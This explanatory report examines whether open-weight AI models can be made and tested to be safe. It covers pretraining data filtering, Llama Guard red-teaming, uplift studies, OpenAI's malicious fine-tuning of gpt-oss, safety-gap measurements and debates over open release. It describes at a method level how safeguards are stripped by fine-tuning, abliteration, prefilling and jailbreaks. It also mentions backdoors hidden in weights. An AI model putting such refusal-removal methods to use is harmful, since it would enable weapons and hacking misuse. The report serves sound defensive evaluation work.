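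O'Brien and colleagues, a team mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, started earlier and removed the relevant text before pretraining. They aimed at what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons but harmless enough to study. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and extracted a list of key terms. Any training document containing fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents at almost no cost.
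2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they contained the unwanted knowledge. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, so that it could tell a dangerous paper from an ordinary biology textbook.

The whole process used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The team also made a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. That removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of which must have been harmless.

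They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, a small scale by current standards. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biothreat questions. When they had to judge answers to those questions one at a time, they did no better than chance. This format matters because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right.

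To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The difference was even clearer when the training data was harmless. The main alternative tested was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid it. The same training didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

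Ten thousand steps is many more than in earlier results, but an attacker could run far more. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is data. The dataset and test questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. It is plausible that data is the obstacle for specialist laboratory knowledge, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

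The result also comes from favourable conditions. The team built the filter's list of terms from the same documents it later used for the attack, so the filter was well matched to the knowledge under test. A developer has to guess which subjects will matter, and might miss some. The models were also too weak to be dangerous even without the filter, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original biothreat test.

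### Supplying the missing facts

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply similar text automatically.

This failure is serious but easy to overstate. The questions were deliberately trivial to answer with the abstract at hand, so the test shows that the models could understand an abstract but doesn't show that they could plan an attack. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help. A model helps more when it can combine many papers or notice which step in a procedure is going wrong, and the test didn't measure either ability.

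Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied passage, so the two methods complement each other. But when the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage, every combination of defences failed. This is probably the most important result for an open release, since anyone with the weights can do both.

The team also tried teaching the model false biology by having another AI model rewrite the scientific papers with errors, then mixing the results into the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text with biology vocabulary helped the models guess answers.

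Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus, because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests needs no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can limit what a model knows but won't make it refuse harmful requests.

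### Moonshot's filter and the problem with code

Moonshot AI applied the idea to a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot also trained a comparison version with the cybersecurity material left in.

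It tested both versions on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

The drop is small compared with the model's improvement over Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The unfiltered successor scored about 57 points higher than K3, and the filtered one scored 48 points higher.

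Even the 9.5-point drop may be partly due to chance. Constantin gives 85.7% for a rival DeepSeek model, and ITHome lists 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All five scores are multiples of 1/21, to the nearest tenth of a percent. This strongly suggests that the benchmark has only 21 tasks, in which case the unfiltered model solved 19 and the filtered one 17, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Independent tests show that the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is good at hacking. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks, and that it never refused a question on safety grounds. Leading closed models still did better on other tests, such as ExploitBench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 and three models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 83 and 100. The release is therefore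 consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what any public model could do in cybersecurity. But a user with the weights now has a much better tool for writing exploits than K3 was.

One likely reason filtering did less here than in *Deep Ignorance* is that it began later. Moonshot started from K3, so its filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* filtered all its training data from the start of pretraining.

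Another explanation is that hacking and programming overlap. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how memory works, follow data through the code and spot where an assumption fails. An attacker does nearly all of this, plus a few extra steps. A filter can remove a tutorial on writing exploits, but it can't remove every example of careful debugging without ruining the model's ability to program. Colville reports that Moonshot attributed the improvement in cybersecurity to better coding data in general. The scores fit that explanation, because K3.1 Pro would otherwise have stayed closer to K3 once the security material was removed. The filter may also have missed much of the security material.

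The benchmark also supplied the source code and a hint, making it an open-book test similar to the one the filtered biology models failed. Real attackers often have the same advantage because much important software has public source code. They can also run an exploit and see at once whether it works, whereas someone trying to produce a dangerous virus has to wait for a laboratory experiment. This immediate feedback means a model can learn from its mistakes without new training documents.

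A stricter filter would also make the model less useful to defenders looking for flaws in their own software. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot says open-weight models can help with old systems that get little attention. Other Chinese developers are considering similar limits. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said at a November 2026 conference in Wuzhen that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities.

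## Can the security of an open model be assessed before release?

A developer can find weaknesses before release and estimate what a capable attacker could do with the weights at that time. But no test can set an upper limit on what people will be able to do with them later.

The first difficulty is deciding what to test. A company that hosts a closed model can test the product its customers will use, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, train it on specialist data or connect it to other software. The published version is therefore only one of many that will exist. In his review of Llama 3.1, Mowshowitz argued that a developer must test what it is "irreversibly causing to exist in the future". Developers cannot build every version, so they choose a few they hope come close to the worst case, and Meta and OpenAI chose very different ones.

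### Red teaming and Llama Guard

Meta published two papers about its tests alongside Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole model family, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers hacking in more detail.

Before release, Meta's red team jailbroke Llama 3 models using prompts, the method it considered closest to what real users would do. Long conversations produced more harmful answers than single requests, and so did mixing several languages. Once a model had started writing harmful text, it often continued. Several attacks worked on successive versions during development.

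Meta also tested the 405-billion-parameter model (405B) with and without Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model. Llama Guard checks requests and answers for 13 kinds of harm, plus the abuse of tools that run code. The table shows how the results changed when it checked both requests and answers. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

| Language | Change in harmful answers | Change in false refusals |
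|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% |
| German | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −48% | +29% |

These are relative changes. Suppose the model alone gave harmful answers to 10 of 100 harmful English requests and refused 5 of 100 harmless ones. With Llama Guard, it would give between one and two harmful answers and refuse about ten harmless requests. The benchmarks are internal to Meta, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

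Wan and colleagues found that Llama Guard roughly halved the 405B model's compliance with a separate set of requests for help with cyberattacks. The rate of false refusals on borderline requests rose from almost zero to 2% when Llama Guard checked only answers, and to 10% when it also checked requests.

Meta's two papers also give different compliance rates, 10.4% and 1%, for tests of whether the 405B model would run malicious code, with no explanation of the difference. Wan and colleagues report that Llama Guard reduced the rate to zero, but they expected real attackers to find ways around it.

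These results are useful to a company that wants to build a safe product from Llama, but they don't apply to someone who runs the model without Llama Guard.

### Meta's uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. In Meta's study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. All teams could use the internet, and all except the control teams could also use Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, software for calculations and a collection of several hundred scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success.

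Teams with Llama did not score significantly better than teams without it. This held for both the 70B and 405B models, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. But Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores. It says a preliminary analysis showed the sample was large enough, but does not say how large an effect the study could detect.

Wan and colleagues described their hacking study in far more detail. They recruited 62 Meta employees, half with experience in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on a different computer using both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers divided each break-in into four phases, from finding the computer's open services to taking full control.

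The novices completed 39 phases with Llama and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant. If Llama had no effect on the novices, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear by chance about a third of the time.

This means only that the study failed to detect an effect. A real improvement of 22% would matter, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only large effects. The order of the stages also complicates the comparison, because participants always used Llama second, when they had an hour's practice but some were running late for meetings. The practice computers were among the easiest available, so the study provides little evidence about harder targets.

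Two further tests used no human attackers. In one, Llama 3 had to persuade another language model, playing the victim, to compromise the victim's own security. Four people scored a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 2.62, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

In the other test, models tried to attack a Windows computer by issuing commands and reading the results. In 23 runs of 100 steps each, Llama 3.1 405B found open ports and sometimes identified vulnerabilities, but never managed to exploit one. Meta reported on release day that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons.

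### Which version did Meta test?

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with its safety training intact, which it considered too easy a test. Mowshowitz raised the same problem, writing that he would count the uplift results only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version, "and even then only partially". He thought the testers should also have been able to fine-tune the model and build software around it, as attackers can.

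Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had already raised a related concern on X, asking whether releasing the 405B model was good for the world, given how cheaply Palisade could remove Llama 3's safeguards. Joshua Saxe, the contact author of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, replied that he respected the concern, and he pointed to Meta's published tests and paper. He was writing the day after the release, two days before the Center's article. He didn't say which version Meta had tested, but the papers partly do.

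| Test | Version of Llama 3 |
|---|---|
| Phishing | "Helpful-only", to separate ability from safety training |
| Hacking with human participants | "Unmoderated" |
| Autonomous attacks | "Unmoderated" |
| Chemical and biological planning | Not stated |

The Center was therefore wrong about the phishing test, understandably, because it relied on Meta's main technical report and the detail is in the other paper. The two hacking tests are harder to judge because Wan and colleagues don't define "unmoderated", which could mean that the model had no safety fine-tuning or only that Llama Guard was off. If only Llama Guard was off, participants may have run into refusals that a real attacker would have removed.

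The Center's objection is valid for biological weapons, its greatest concern. Meta gave no evidence that the teams had a model without refusals. If the model sometimes refused to help them, the study would have underestimated what the same weights could do after abliteration.

Mowshowitz's second objection applies to all the tests, since Meta did not fine-tune Llama for any of these tasks or give it sophisticated software. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did so might get further. They cite Naptime, a Google project that gave language models better tools for finding software flaws. It raised scores on an earlier version of CyberSecEval by up to 20 times, which could easily be enough to make a reassuring result worrying.

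### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI came much closer to what these critics wanted when it tested gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes *malicious fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible at a harmful task. The researchers did this with a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

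OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. For biology, it then continued reinforcement learning with the model able to use a web browser. The training data included public biology questions, OpenAI's own datasets, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3.

One test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the planned release would have shown that its refusals worked, but not how well the model could answer after fine-tuning.

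The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. When an open model refused, they used jailbreaks and repeated tries to get an answer.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
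| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better |

The model still did worse than human experts at finding what was wrong with a protocol, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to do this. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

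The researchers trained the model for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles whose answer is a hidden piece of text. They gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. The training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they remained below o3's. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

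The fine-tuned model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising ideas. It didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having the model choose among several next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were another possibility. The formula given earlier for the chance of success in *k* tries assumes that the tries are independent, but a model often fails in the same way each time. OpenAI allowed for this with an extra number, α:

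P(at least one success in *k* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

When α is 1, this is the original formula. If *p* is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 tries count as only 10 independent ones, and the chance of success is 65% instead of nearly 100%. The researchers fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many tries, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

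### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed worse than o3 and only slightly better than other open models, so the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They say the results contributed to the release decision but did not settle it.

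The study's reasoning holds up fairly well, partly because it doesn't depend on refusals. The researchers assumed from the start that attackers would get past them, so the jailbreak of gpt-oss within hours of its release didn't contradict the study. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the others, which probably exaggerated its lead.

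The safety margin was smaller in biology than in hacking. OpenAI had started treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. The researchers also say they may have underestimated the model because their datasets were fairly small, their software was simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

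OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data taken from several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss. A comparison with o4-mini, a model with similar general ability and no such reduction, tested whether this had made a difference. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. The reduction had apparently achieved little, which also suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the removed data.

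As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no developer besides OpenAI that had reported testing a leading open-weight model with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Measuring the safety gap

Malicious fine-tuning requires specialist data and a lot of computing. FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit offers a cheaper test. It removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration, then measures the model again. The *safety gap* is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after, using the estimate introduced earlier:

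safety gap = (accuracy × compliance after removal) − (accuracy × compliance before removal)

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge. It complies with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after its safeguards are removed. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, so the safety gap is 0.595.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from six Llama 3 models by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful examples. The table gives their results for biology, with products and gaps calculated from their rounded published figures. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 in any model.

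| Model | Accuracy after | Compliance before → after | Accuracy × compliance before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
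| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

As released, the smallest and largest models look almost equally safe. After fine-tuning, the largest has about twice the effective dangerous capability of the smallest. Its greater knowledge explains somewhat more than half of that difference. The rest arises because the largest model answers more often than the smallest after the same kind of fine-tuning.

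A small safety gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. Llama 3.1 70B has one of the smallest gaps in the table because it complied with 39% of dangerous requests before anyone tampered with it. The gap can even be negative, as with Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose score fell from about 0.38 to 0.23 when fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant. The gap shows how misleading it would be to test only the released version, but the score after the safeguards are removed is a better guide to how dangerous the model could become.

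That score depends on the removal method. Abliteration raised the compliance of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.98 and its score to about 0.73, higher than the 405B model's 0.68. The researchers couldn't make a good abliterated version of the 405B model, so its lower score reflects a less effective attack, not less knowledge of biology. If abliteration had raised the 405B model's compliance to 0.99, it would have scored about 0.84.

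To measure accidental damage, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on 50 examples with only safe answers, including some refusals. Compliance still rose from 0.00 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.03 to 0.60 in the 405B model. A developer that tests only for deliberate misuse would miss this problem.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance is also a rough method, because it combines results from two different sets of questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of dangerous questions and is willing to answer 50%. The product is 35%, but the share it answers correctly could be as low as 20% if it refuses mainly questions it could answer correctly, or as high as 50% if it refuses mainly those it would get wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the estimate will be too high if models know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the accuracy test. They know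 of no public test that measures accuracy and compliance together, and publishing one could help attackers.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness. A failed attack shows only that one method, used by one team with a certain amount of effort, did not work. If a developer tries several ways of modifying a model, the most capable version it produces sets a minimum for the worst case:

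true worst case ≥ most capable version the developer produced

More testing can raise this minimum, but no amount of testing can establish a maximum. Meta's test of autonomous attacks, in which all 23 runs failed, shows how much uncertainty can remain. If each run had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of 23 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^23. That is still 5% when *p* is about 12%, so the result is compatible with any success rate up to roughly that level. If the true rate were 1%, all 23 runs would fail about 79% of the time, but an attacker who made 300 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This calculation applies only to the model and software that Meta used.

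The worst case can also get worse after release, even though the original weights never change. Someone may publish a better training method, a new dataset or software that helps models plan and use tools. Naptime improved scores without changing the models. Casper and colleagues call this hidden potential a "capability overhang" and note that researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models. The developer can repeat its tests when a new technique appears, but can't fix the copies people already have.

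Testing before release is still useful. OpenAI put far more effort into trying to turn gpt-oss into a dangerous hacking model than most attackers could, so its failure is decent evidence that they would have failed too, at least in 2025. This result is more informative than a test in which the model just refused. A developer can also allow for better attacks in the future by releasing only models that remain well below a danger threshold after its best attempt to reach it, though it has to guess how large a margin future research will require.

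### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

A good estimate of what a model can do isn't enough to determine whether releasing it would make the world more dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argue for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models, the internet and other tools. Releasing a model that repeats facts from a library book adds little risk, however alarming its answers look.

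The result of a pre-release assessment depends on what the developer compares the model with. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 63 out of 100 on a measure of how much it helps with a harmful task.

| What attackers could already use | Illustrative score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 20 | 43 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 60 | 3 |
| The best closed model, if they can jailbreak it | 70 | 0 |

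Someone could justify the release by citing the last row or oppose it by citing the first, though both rows describe the same model. Meta's uplift studies used the internet as their baseline, which is the most demanding comparison of the three. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with other models, but also checked it against the company's own absolute threshold.

The closed-model baseline is the easiest to abuse, because it assumes that attackers can get a hosted model's full capabilities. OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what someone might obtain through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This generous assumption about attackers makes the open model appear to add less to what they can already do. For someone who lacks the resources to jailbreak the best-protected hosted models, the best open-weight model is the more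 realistic alternative.

Comparing each release only with earlier open models can hide how much small increases in risk add up. If the best open model scores 60 and each new one adds 3 points, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the score is 90. OpenAI's researchers warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" threshold if progress continues.

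The baseline also changes over time. By late 2026 people could download much stronger models than gpt-oss, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so removing gpt-oss from the internet would probably make little difference to attackers. But OpenAI's decision to release it in August 2025 has to be judged against the alternatives that existed then, so the later models don't prove that the decision was right.

### Unsolved measurement problems

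Casper and colleagues list several reasons why developers still lack a standard test for open-weight models. Test results can change greatly with the training settings, the data and the way testers prompt the modified model. Researchers also disagree on how to measure an attacker's effort, which they may count in training steps, tokens, computing power or hours of work. A defence can look strong on one of these measures and weak on another.

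Most tests also concentrate on fine-tuning. People can make a model less safe by merging it with another, deleting some of its weights or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, and nobody has systematically tried these methods against tamper-resistant safeguards. Testing every combination would be impractical. TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit make some comparisons easier, but neither covers the full range of attacks. Until researchers know which attacks are redundant, a developer can't be sure a small set of tests is enough. If everyone used the same small set, developers might design superficial safeguards to pass it.

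A developer can partly assess an open model's security through staged release, in which it offers hosted access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the hosted stage can include fine-tuning. A developer that intends to publish the weights has reason not to screen customers' training data during this stage, because it wants to see what people will do once they have the weights. The most careful attackers would probably wait for the download, when nobody can watch them. But if an ordinary customer's fine-tuning makes the model unexpectedly dangerous, the developer can still decide not to release it.

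## Does open release make models more secure?

Open release can make a model more secure for a company building a safe product from it, because outsiders find weaknesses and the company can act on them. It doesn't make the model harder for others to misuse. Whether wide access protects society depends on the harm. The case that it does is fairly good for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix the software under attack, and much weaker for biological weapons.

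### Zuckerberg's argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the security argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He discussed unintentional and intentional harm separately.

Zuckerberg thought most fears about AI, including most science fiction catastrophes, were about unintentional harm. He argued that open models should be much safer against such harm because anyone can examine them. In a passage Platformer quoted, he added that open-source software had historically been more secure "for this reason".

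Zuckerberg's argument about intentional harm depends on who has more computing power. If everyone has the same model, a large organisation can run far more copies of it than a fraudster can. He pointed to Meta's social networks, which the company protects by running AI systems at scale. He thought secrecy would fail against hostile states because China would steal closed models. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from the researcher Lennart Heim, who said that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a public release gives it to everyone, including attackers who could never have stolen it. Heim also thought weights were easier to protect than ideas or code, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to copy unnoticed.

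### The July 2026 letter

Two years later, much of the technology industry endorsed a similar argument. More than 70 companies signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, and 235 had signed by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models.

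The signers concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that if a few companies hold all the capable models, each company is a single point of failure, and its models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Like Zuckerberg, they cite open-source software as evidence that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

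The letter contains no measurements, and many of its signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers for them. But Google and OpenAI, which make much of their money from closed models, also signed.

### Following a flaw through four steps

Open-source software becomes more secure when people find its flaws and the repairs reach the computers that run it. In 2014, for example, researchers found Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The faulty code had been public for about two years, so openness hadn't helped people find the flaw quickly. But the repair took only a few lines, and website owners had good reason to install it.

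The share of copies that end up repaired is roughly

repaired = found × fixable × delivered × installed

where each term is the share that gets through that step. Suppose people find 90% of flaws and can fix all of those, the fixes reach 95% of users, and 80% of those users install them. Then 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.8 gives about 68%. If nobody installs the fix, the result is zero, however good the first three steps are.

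| Step | Open-source software | Open model run by someone who wants safety | Open model run by someone hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | People read the code and test the program | People test the model but can't read its weights like code | The published finding may help with misuse |
| Someone can fix it | A programmer changes the faulty lines | The developer retrains the model, or the deployer adds a filter | The user can remove the new safeguard |
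| The fix reaches users | Update systems deliver it | The developer publishes a new version, but modified copies need their own fix | The user can ignore the new version |
| Users install it | Most want to, because the flaw endangers them | The deployer wants to, after testing | The user keeps the old copy |

Outsiders quickly find some flaws in open models. For example, FAR.AI published its prefilling attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro four days after the weights appeared. But outsiders mostly test these models by trying inputs and observing the outputs, which they can also do with a hosted model. A programmer reviewing source code might notice an instruction that opens a back door when someone enters a certain password. In a model, the same back door is spread across billions of numbers, and a tester may have to guess the trigger to find it.

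Outsiders can sometimes repair a model too. Qi and colleagues did not develop Llama 2, but they made it far more resistant to prefilling by training it further. Such repairs are harder to check than a corrected line of code, because retraining changes many weights at once and may make the model refuse harmless requests. It is often simpler for a deployer to put a filter around the model.

Safety fixes reach users less reliably than software updates do because people modify models so much. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on its own documents and Meta then publishes a safer Llama. The hospital has to fine-tune and test the new version, and anyone who compressed the old model for home computers has to compress the new one. A careful organisation can still do all this, so the comparison with software holds reasonably well for safe deployment.

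The argument that open release makes models more secure fails for misuse because the person with the flawed copy doesn't want to fix it. A web server's owner wants flaws patched because strangers can use them to attack the owner, but the owner of a jailbroken model is the attacker. Mowshowitz makes this point about Linux, the open-source operating system, which becomes safer under wide scrutiny because "what is safe for the user is safe for others".

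The difference also affects how researchers should disclose attacks. Someone who discovers a software flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and waits for a patch before publishing. The delay protects nearly everyone who updates promptly. With an open-weight model, the delay gives honest deployers time to add a filter, but the published attack will still work on old copies years later.

### Objections and replies

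Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has also rejected the comparison with software. In interviews he has argued that people fine-tune released models for their own purposes rather than checking the weights for errors, as a programmer might check lines of code. He also objects that training a powerful model from scratch is too expensive for most people who would misuse it, and that releasing the weights removes that barrier. He has a point, since removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train the model.

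Mowshowitz also objects to Zuckerberg's claim about computing power. He argues that Meta can protect its networks partly because its tools are better than the spammers'. Giving both sides the same model removes that advantage, and he sees no reason to assume that running more copies will make up for it. He also stresses that nobody can recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a flaw in Linux mostly harms its users, who can fix it and try again.

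He considered Llama 3.1 safe enough to publish and wants to limit how capable an open model may be at any given time, not to rule out releasing weights altogether. Much of the argument is therefore about where to set that limit, although Zuckerberg's essay presents a choice between a world with open models and a world without them.

One reply to Mowshowitz is that defenders still have better tools than the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The best open model was therefore four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI,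 the US government's AI testing centre, also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6.

A defender with access to the best closed models therefore has a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. This head start is useful, but it is short for a hospital with old equipment, and it is shrinking. It also helps only the defenders that closed-model companies choose to serve.

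### Research on open models

Researchers have learned a good deal about defending models in general by studying open weights. An outsider with only a chat window could not have found the refusal direction or measured how few tokens into a response safety training reaches. These findings also matter to developers of closed models, because those models may have the same weaknesses.

Strings computed from open weights can also jailbreak closed models. This discovery gave attackers a new method, but companies also learned that hiding their weights would not protect their models from it.

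Two things weaken this as an argument for releasing the most capable models. Closed developers could have run the same experiments privately, although they might have published less. The researchers also didn't need the best models, so releasing modestly capable ones would have been enough. Some of the research has helped attackers as much as defenders, since abliteration is also based on the refusal direction. The work has made closed models safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

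### What a host can do after a jailbreak

Keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself make the model secure. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek's hosted model with a jailbreak that was already on social media, and Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The important difference is that the developer of a closed model can still intervene after a jailbreak. On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Platformer noted that Meta's rivals could shut down a rogue system, while Meta might not be able to.

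Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what a host did in one such case. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to selected defenders. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality fast enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

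Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Every customer got the new safeguard at once and nobody could keep an old copy without it, so two of the four steps, delivery and installation, were both at 100%.

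A host that controls its model may still respond out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others could try to check the comparison.

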